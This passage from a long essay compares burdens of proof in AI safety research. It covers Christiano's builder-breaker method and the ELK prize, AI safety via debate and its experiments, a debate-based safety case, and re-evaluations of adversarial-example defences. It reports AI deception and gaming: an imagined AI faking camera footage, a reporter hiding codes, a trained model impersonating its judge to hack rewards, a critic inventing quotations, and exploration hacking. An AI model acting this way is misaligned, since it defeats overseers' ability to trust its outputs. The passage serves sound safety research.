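Gordon and colleagues leave the ranking of arguments to whoever uses the model, such as the jury in a criminal trial. Prakken and Sartor likewise say that logic cannot supply the standards for comparing arguments. In the 2009 version, an audience assigns the weights. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) allows the audience to be a neutral third party or the respondent, depending on the type of dialogue. The choice of audience could decide the result of a safety dispute, because a company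 that weighed the tester's transcript itself could give it 0.2 and pass the stricter standard.

Bayesians have a partial answer. A likelihood ratio depends on rates that somebody could in principle measure, so we can tell which experiment would correct even an invented ratio, like those in Kaur's illustrations, but not which would correct an argument weight of 0.5.

The numerical version also compares only the heaviest argument on each side. Ten different transcripts, each with a weight of 0.5, count no more than one such transcript, so the company still wins on a preponderance. This protects the company from a tester who rephrases one trick a hundred times, but it also gives no extra weight to ten independent failures. In Bayesian terms, ten independent findings that each doubled the odds of danger would multiply those odds by 1,024.

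Prakken and Sartor recognise a similar difficulty when several witnesses support the same claim, and refer to Prakken's method for combining such arguments. A board using the simpler model could treat the ten transcripts as a single argument that the chatbot fails in ten different ways, and give it a weight of 0.8, but it would first have to work out for itself how many of the ten showed the same failure.

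## Builder and breaker: when a plausible failure story is enough

The tester in the chatbot dispute had a transcript as evidence, and Thiokol's engineers had blackened grease. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, require much less from an attacker. They reject a proposed training method once somebody can tell a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, even if nobody has built the system and the story may never happen.

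Paul Christiano, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between two jobs. As the builder, he proposes a way to train an AI. As the breaker, he looks for a story in which that training produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or in which the method costs so much that developers who use it cannot compete. If he finds one, he goes back to building. The builder is the defender and the breaker is the attacker, although one person may play both roles.

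Christiano's first example is an AI that learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video should get the best rating. In the breaker's story, the AI finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people fake footage more pleasing than anything that could really happen. He thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. Even so, he rejected the method because the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world.

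### Why the builder accepts such a high bar

It is usually easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice, so researchers can get through many ideas quickly. They can also use very simple imaginary cases, since a method meant to work in every case has to work in those. A method that survived would have a good chance of working on future AI systems that researchers know little about. Christiano put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 per cent. If he failed, he hoped at least to identify simple situations where misalignment seems unavoidable.

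Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) add in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another.

This low bar is also easier to justify because a mistaken rejection does little harm. A release board that acts on a false failure claim withdraws a product people use, but Christiano usually only sets aside an idea on paper, and he can return to it later. Even a very improbable story can therefore be reason enough to try something else.

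### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

Christiano and colleagues play the game on a single problem. An imaginary AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake. The predictor would have to represent the swap in its internal calculations to forecast the picture correctly. The researchers want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from those calculations.

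The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people know the right answers. The breaker replies that two different reporters would pass this training perfectly. A "direct translator" would convert the predictor's information into human terms. A "human simulator" would answer with whatever a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people are right, so the training cannot distinguish them. If the AI later fools people with a fake diamond, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

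The builder next proposes that the answers come from a person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and she exploits number 9. A watcher who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will be wrong, so a reporter that imitates him will score badly. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough watcher, who checks all hundred. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it will miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no human understands.

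The builder then gives people AI assistants, perhaps ones that debate each other, to help them learn the missing science. The breaker replies that ordinary machine training may acquire knowledge far more efficiently than any process that people can follow, so the lessons might take more resources than training the vault's AI did. Finally, the builder proposes "imitative generalization", which searches directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker objects that the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people who adopted it could not answer the question. Christiano and colleagues then consider methods that penalise the human simulator during training, and find counterexamples to those too.

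The breaker must give a logically and physically possible story in which the reporter's answer is plainly wrong about something people understand. The AI in the story must also understand the question and have the information to answer it correctly. The builder can demand more detail and wins if the details conflict, but he can't win by calling the story unlikely. In legal terms, the breaker has a burden of production, and the builder must then persuade everyone that the story is impossible.

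### The prize for builders

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 to play the builder. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to survive every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it did not have to solve the problem. The rules listed nine features of the hard cases, for example that imitating a person might take far less computation than translating honestly. Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

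According to *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC described counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, and had already considered most of the approaches.

The judges' decisions depended on how much the breaker had to assume. Many entrants wanted to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, because honest answers ought to be useful. The breaker replied that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick was essentially always available, so proposals it defeated received only honourable mentions. Other entrants removed the reporter's choice of words and checked its answers for consistency. To defeat these proposals, the breaker had to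 imagine a reporter that hid its code in facts nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted this as a substantial new assumption and awarded the proposals prizes.

Under this way of judging, an attack counts as weaker if it needs a stranger world, even when it still wins the round. But ARC supplied both the breaker and the judge, and it admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

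### What counts as plausible

Replying to a comment on *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". This presumption favours the breaker, but the builder can rebut it by asking for details. Christiano once did this to his own story against imitative generalization. In the story, an AI predicted the world by simulating its atoms. He realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which made such a detailed simulation impossible. He then changed the story so that the AI merely used concepts unfamiliar to people, and the original difficulty returned.

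Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that a single story seems to defeat every proposal. The builder fails to foresee some circumstance, the AI learns a rule that fails in it, and then the circumstance arises. Christiano replied that he would want to know what the rule was and why its failure would kill anyone. He agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion, since no story can include every detail. Shah said he could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about this.

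That is a serious weakness in a standard of proof, because two competent judges could disagree about the same story and have no way to settle it. Christiano's defence is that cryptographers also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only later developed precise definitions. Alignment researchers may do the same, but until they do, the result of a round depends partly on who is judging.

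### When the conclusion only has to be probable

Abram Demski, who won one of ARC's prizes, proposed a version in which the builder can argue that a plan will probably work, but must state the assumptions that make a counterexample improbable. For example, if a plan needs at least one of several coin flips to come up heads, the breaker can object that they might all come up tails. With ten flips, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion flips, the chance is small enough to ignore. Demski adds that an improbable counterexample still matters if it suggests many others like it, because together they may be too probable to dismiss.

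He also sees the game as cooperative. The breaker should look for objections that eliminate many similar plans at once, and outsiders should not mistake the objections for predictions. A breaker who asks "what if the AI learns to manipulate its reward?" is not claiming that it will.

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, objected that the game pushes people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are searching a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. The breaker says the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead, since both goals fit the training. Turner conjectured that an AI already trained on human data would attach the reward to its concept of a diamond before it had a detailed model of its own training. He thought experiments could reduce the uncertainty, and worried that before anyone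 ran them, researchers would give up on simple training.

Demski answered that Turner's conjecture was a perfectly good move for the builder, and so was running the experiment. He said that if players treat every counterexample as final and never return to the ideas they dropped, the players are at fault. But he admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he doubted that results from today's systems would hold for much more capable ones. Turner accepted that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it.

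Demski's answer works for his own version but not for Christiano's, in which the builder isn't allowed to reply that a story is improbable. In Christiano's version, Turner's objection shows that mistakenly rejecting an idea is not always a small loss. Researchers lose almost nothing by putting aside a bad idea, but they may lose years if they abandon the one idea that would have worked.

### Rejecting ideas and rejecting systems

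The breaker's low burden of proof is useful for choosing what to work on. Variations on the human simulator defeated one proposal after another before anyone had trained a model. They also led ARC to suspect that better training data would never be enough, and that a solution would have to use information about the model's internals.

A proposal that survives the game may still be unsafe. Christiano expected, even at best, some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, and he wanted a great deal of experimental work after that. As with red teams, those failed attempts would be strong evidence only if breakers usually find the flaws that exist.

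A proposal that loses the game can still be useful. Developers still train models on human feedback, although that method lost to Christiano's first failure story. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gave only a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Few of those methods would survive his game, so he evidently expects some methods with plausible failure stories to be good enough for a long time, if developers apply them well.

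A release board that adopted the breaker's standard could never approve anything. The *Challenger* engineers would have won their argument under it, because a cold O-ring sealing too late was a plausible failure story. But hot gas had also got past a ring on a 75°F flight, so the same rule would have grounded the shuttle in summer too. A more sensible board would order a test when it heard a detailed story and require stronger evidence for withdrawal.

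### From stories to predictions

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work has moved towards claims that experiments could refute. After the prize, its approach to the diamond problem centred on what it calls the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason not to. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which would let researchers predict a model's behaviour by analysing its internal calculations as well as by running it.

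David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) explains why he became very sceptical of this plan while working at ARC. Some regularities have no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If the method allows that as a brute fact, it might also allow "the model behaves well when asked" and so miss a model that is only pretending. ARC replied in 2026 that it now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from outside. For instance, it expects to be able to calculate how much less often a chess-playing model wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

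In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes two bets behind this work. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50 per cent likely that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. He puts ARC's chance of meeting its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

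## AI safety via debate: when a flaw exists but cannot be shown

The breaker in Christiano's game can win with a plausible story. Three years before describing it, Christiano helped propose a contest with a much stricter rule for the attacker, who has to lead a judge to a specific mistake the judge can check.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win. The systems can be far more capable than the judge, who only has to understand the last point in dispute.

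### A judge who checks one step

Suppose Alice, one of the systems, claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge cannot count them all. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, names the wrong half, and Alice splits it again. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime and checks that Alice's counts add up.

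Irving and colleagues hoped that, for most subjects, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both systems would be to tell the truth.

They also put the idea in mathematical terms. Let $H(q,x,y)=1$ if the judge sides with Alice on question $q$ after she argues $x$ and Bob replies $y$. Alice can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that she has an argument that survives every possible reply. This is the same "every" that makes safety claims hard to prove. If Bob always finds the best reply, though, the judge needs to hear only one. With more rounds, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take impossibly long. But the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

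Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them correct, by revealing pixels to a judge. The judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits from six random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9 per cent of six-pixel debates. It won only 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance, which is a good reason to make each side commit to a precise claim.

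### One false step in a hundred

Bob can win the argument about primes because he can count them himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated tricky physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and exactly one is false. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the judge will check only the step Bob names, Bob has to guess, and he has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the flaw. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half does not help, because he has to guess the right half each time.

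Now suppose that the conclusion is true and all 100 steps are sound. A dishonest Bob can say that there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it, exactly as an honest Bob would about the false argument. The judge's rule decides both cases:

| Judge's rule | One false step in 100 | All 100 steps true |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless Bob's chosen step is false | Accepts 99% of the time | Accepts |
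| Check ten random steps and accept if all are true | Accepts 90% of the time | Accepts |
| Reject unless somebody has checked every step, with time for only ten | Rejects | Rejects |
| Check all 100 steps | Rejects | Accepts |

Only the last rule separates true arguments from false ones, and a judge who could follow it would not need a debate. Ten clean checks would lower the judge's probability of a hidden flaw only from 50 to 47 per cent. The judge could choose a default verdict by comparing the harm of accepting a false argument with the harm of rejecting a true one, but the true and the false argument would then usually get the same verdict.

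Small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37 per cent sure of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments about physics problems, and in some of them the judge would often have needed at least 99 per cent confidence in a single step to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect.

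A simple example is RSA-2048, a large number that nobody is known to have factored, although a quick test shows it isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work. The honest debater might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find but that a mistake in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to spot. His opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be real evidence that the proof is sound, as a strong red team's failure is evidence that a system is. But for every physics question they studied, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct a dishonest argument that they could not distinguish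 from an honest one.

One solution is to require a complete written argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. A system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, so the judge would lose most of the saved effort that made debate attractive.

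### Probabilities instead of a located flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate but change what the attacker has to produce. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part of her argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

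1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability for the claim at issue. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. If these imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses. If they imply the opposite, she loses.
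4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. The possible gains and losses grow with each round.
5. When they reach a subclaim simple enough for a person, the judge decides whether it is true, and the rules compare Bob's last probability with that verdict.

Consider the 100-step argument with one false step, simplified to a single split. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99 per cent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent with each other. Alice picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her average gain is

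$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

Alice would have won 99 times in 100 under the older rules. Bob still has a burden of production, because he must commit to numbers, but he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice has the burden of persuasion, since Bob wins if neither can find a mistake in his estimates. Boisjoly would have had an easier task under these rules on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. He could have offered a rough probability that the seals would fail, and NASA's managers would have had to show that it was too high.

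### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Alice now has the difficulty. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. Alice can pick any step and say that 99 per cent is too low, but she gains only 0.01, even though Bob has denied a true conclusion. He did this by being wrong about each step by only one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption they call stability. It requires that if each subclaim's correct answer is changed with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. When $\rho$ is small, slight errors in the subclaims cannot do much harm to the conclusion. In the 100-step argument $\rho$ is 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

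Arguments that combine many separate pieces of evidence do much better. Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. Her claim still holds if fewer than a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. In this example, $\rho$ is only 4.

The theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least

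$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

where $d$ is the depth of the argument, however much computing power Bob has. On the other side, for any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta.$$

This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, and the margin $\eta$ shrinks as he uses more. With $\rho=4$ and $d=2$, an honest Alice is guaranteed at least 1/64, while an Alice who is right half the time gets at most 1/128 plus the margin. Developers who train both systems until neither can do better should therefore get an Alice who is nearly always right.

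Stability affects usefulness more than safety. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the judge rejects some truths but does not have to accept obfuscated falsehoods. The protocol applies the cautious rule from the table, with an exemption for arguments that can survive a few mistakes. The exemption does little for mathematical proofs, in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and debate the rest.

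The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find him in some other way. The computation he needs also grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split, so Alice could not in practice present 100 steps at once. She would have to divide them into small groups over several rounds. Dividing them into pairs gives $\rho=2$ at each split, but these factors multiply, so after seven splits the total is back above 100.

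An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. Despite the word "avoiding" in the title, the abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

### Experiments with people and language models

The early experiments mostly used questions about short stories. Debaters who had read a story argued for different answers, and a judge chose between them. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not significantly help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a better result from longer debates. The judge could not read the story but could question the debaters, who quoted passages from it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes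 a study by Khan and colleagues from the same year, in which both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

These studies usually compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That is a weak comparison, because nobody would design a real adviser to lie so often. Hiding the story from the judges also favoured debate, since the debaters could help just by quoting the right passage. In another 2024 study, in which judges could see everything the debaters saw, judges did not consistently do better with debate than on their own.

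*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged the solution. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and compared debate with having an adviser defend its own solution. For three of five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones.

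Debate made no difference on the other two pairs. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken. It treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself, when it should have tested the objection. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that requiring attackers to produce a specific objection achieves little if the judge doesn't check it. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

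Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate for training, as its inventors had intended, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One Gemini model solved mathematics problems as Alice and criticised the solutions as Bob. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

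When trained without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and then stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability matters more, because without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

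Bob, the critic, also learned to exploit the judge. He was rewarded only when Alice lost, so he learned to object to nearly everything, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, but a subtle error may take more words than that to explain. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. An attacker who can win by bluffing has almost no burden of proof, even if the rules impose one. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate.

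*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 decisions by human judges across five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

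This is better evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs than that it produces reliable verdicts, since guessing would have been right half the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their statistical test does not support this. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. That counts against the hope that truth has a natural advantage, although more varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

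None of these experiments used prover-estimator debate. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed experiments with language models as future work.

### What a safety case would still have to establish

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to prove in order to rely on debate. It considers a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch makes four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible, that good play produces correct answers except in a small fraction of cases, that the error rate stays low while the company uses the agent, and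 that errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Each claim depends on something that nobody has established. The agent might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, list several ideas for detecting it, and admit they don't know how to rule it out. They also need a proof that short debates give nearly the same results as an impossibly long debate that follows every argument to its end. They expected prover-estimator debate to supply the proof, but that method requires stability, and they left the space for evidence of stability blank.

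Even the impossibly long debate might give wrong answers. A debater could change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to another, and a judge who sees only the final steps would miss the inconsistency. Some versions of debate let an opponent cross-examine earlier statements to prevent this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

To support the last two claims, the company would keep training the agent while using it, and run it in an isolated data centre that is regularly reset. These measures are meant to prevent a few bad answers from doing great harm. The argument does not cover uses where a single error could be catastrophic.

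Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of such a case to secure. The judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but mistakes they share will not. If stability fails, the company gets no answer to some questions and can look for another method. But if the judges share a false belief, training will reward the agent for agreeing with it, and the company may see only an agent that keeps winning its debates.

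## Defences against adversarial examples: claims that fell to later tests

Researchers who defend image-recognition programs need a judge less than debaters do, because anyone can run the program on pictures an attacker has altered and count its mistakes. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) calls this check trivial. Even so, when independent researchers re-examined published defences in 2018 and 2020, they found most were much weaker than their inventors had claimed.

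### What a defence paper claims

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make a program give a wrong answer. A program may recognise a photograph of a cat, for example, but label it a truck after changes that no person would notice. Let $f(x)$ be the program's label for picture $x$, and let $y$ be the correct label. The program withstands every change up to size $\varepsilon$ if

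$$\forall x' :\; \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=y.$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a program still classifies correctly when an adversary may alter them within a set limit. Defence papers usually claim that it stays above some figure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of how to state such a claim: 90 per cent accuracy against an adversary who knows everything about the program and may change each colour value by up to 0.031. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so this is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

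To refute a claim that a program's robust accuracy is at least 90 per cent, an attacker must fool the program on more than 10 per cent of the test pictures. If the program still labels 90 per cent of the pictures correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried, its robust accuracy is at most 90 per cent, and a better attack might lower that limit to zero.

Researchers normally attack their own defence before publishing it, and report the model's remaining accuracy. This is weak evidence, partly because the standard attacks were tuned to earlier defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them. Such a failure is almost no evidence that the defence works, and an inventor who has spent months on a defence has little wish to find the mistake.

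### Nine defences at one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two with proofs and one that assumed an adversary with limited knowledge, leaving nine. They tested each on the kind of images and the size of change that its authors had chosen. Six failed completely, one failed partly and two held up.

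The seven defences that failed shared a fault. Standard attacks look for a harmful change to a picture by calculating the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would most increase the program's error. These defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient. Some of their inventors had done this by accident. The standard attacks then failed to find the harmful pictures, although they still existed.

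| Defence | Accuracy its authors reported under attack | Accuracy after re-evaluation | What the authors' test had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding brightness as rows of ones and zeros, with extra training | 80% | 30% | A supposedly weaker attack had already done better |
| Resizing and padding pictures at random | 32.8% | 0% | They dismissed a stronger test as computationally impossible |
| "Cleaning" each picture before labelling it | 46% | 9% | They thought an attack on the whole system was too difficult |

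A careful reader could have noticed the problem with the first defence. In the original evaluation, the main attack used full knowledge of the program and left accuracy at 80 per cent, but pictures made to fool a different program reduced it to 67 per cent. An attack with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it, so the main attack was probably not working.

The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, in which the program learns to label adversarial examples created during training. One kept 47 per cent accuracy. The other kept only 15 per cent against changes half as large, but its developers had claimed just 16 per cent. According to Athalye and colleagues, they had claimed so little because they had tested the defence with a strong attack.

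The attackers also made a mistake. One of the six complete failures was a defence that randomly switches off parts of the program, and Athalye and colleagues reported that they had reduced its accuracy to zero. Two years later, the defence's lead inventor and the attacker who had rebuilt it published a joint correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). They explain that the original defence averaged the program's answers over many runs, but the rebuilt version did not. The published attack did not work against the correct version, though a modified attack cut its accuracy to 0.1 per cent. The attackers were right that the defence was weak, but they had no valid evidence for this until the correction. Dhillon and Carlini say that nobody would have found the error if both sides had not released their code.

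### Thirteen defences with better tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no authors in 2017 had tried attacks designed for their own defence, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these attacks were thorough enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences, each based on a different idea, from three leading conferences.

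They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences, in most cases to that of an undefended program, without needing new techniques. Some authors had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, but had not adapted the attack. Others had guided their attack by a score that was a poor measure of success, so even finding the highest possible score could fail to fool the program. Many of the original attacks were also more complicated than necessary, which makes faults harder to find. Several authors had added adversarial training to their own defence, and the combination was often weaker than adversarial training alone.

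Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind every defence. One group did not reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked.

The 2018 figure of seven out of nine is the better estimate of how often published defences fail, because it covers every defence of one type at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate different ideas, so their thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of that rate. Reviewers had accepted all 22 defences, so acceptance by a good conference was poor evidence that a defence worked. In 2025 *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that stronger attacks adapted to each defence also got past defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules.

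### What each side owes

Carlini and colleagues drew up a checklist for researchers who propose defences. Researchers should first state a threat model, which sets out what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or refuted by almost anything. They should assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, though they may keep something like an encryption key secret if they can replace it easily and nobody can work it out by using the program. Athalye and colleagues add that researchers should not artificially limit the adversary's computing time, since an attack still counts if it takes ten seconds instead of one.

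Second, authors should try to defeat their own defence with attacks designed for it, and explain why each promising attack fails. Third, they should release their code and the trained model, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the nine defences as testing them.

Attackers have duties too. If a defence paper claims protection only against changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes does not refute that claim. Carlini and colleagues think successful attacks of this kind are still worth publishing, because they may show that the defence has little practical use, but they don't count them as breaking it. Attackers must also let others repeat their results. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks and offered the defences' authors the altered pictures.

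These duties resemble those in a reactor hearing, except that defenders choose the scope of the dispute. They could specify an adversary so weak that their claim would be true but useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore require defenders to justify the limits they place on the adversary, and consider stopping an adversary who doesn't know the defence exists a bare minimum.

Researchers now also use a standard test called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a response to the checklist. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses it for every entry, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 programs in one of its main categories. A shared test stops authors from choosing a weak one. But Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences,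 and concluded that nobody can fully automate the search for the right attack. A good AutoAttack score should therefore be the start of an evaluation.

Attackers and defenders have a harder time agreeing on such terms for language models than for pictures, where both sides accept what a small change is and which label is correct. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that problems with language models are less clearly defined, and harder to solve and evaluate. The dispute over the poison-gas transcript is an example.

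### Claims with a proof

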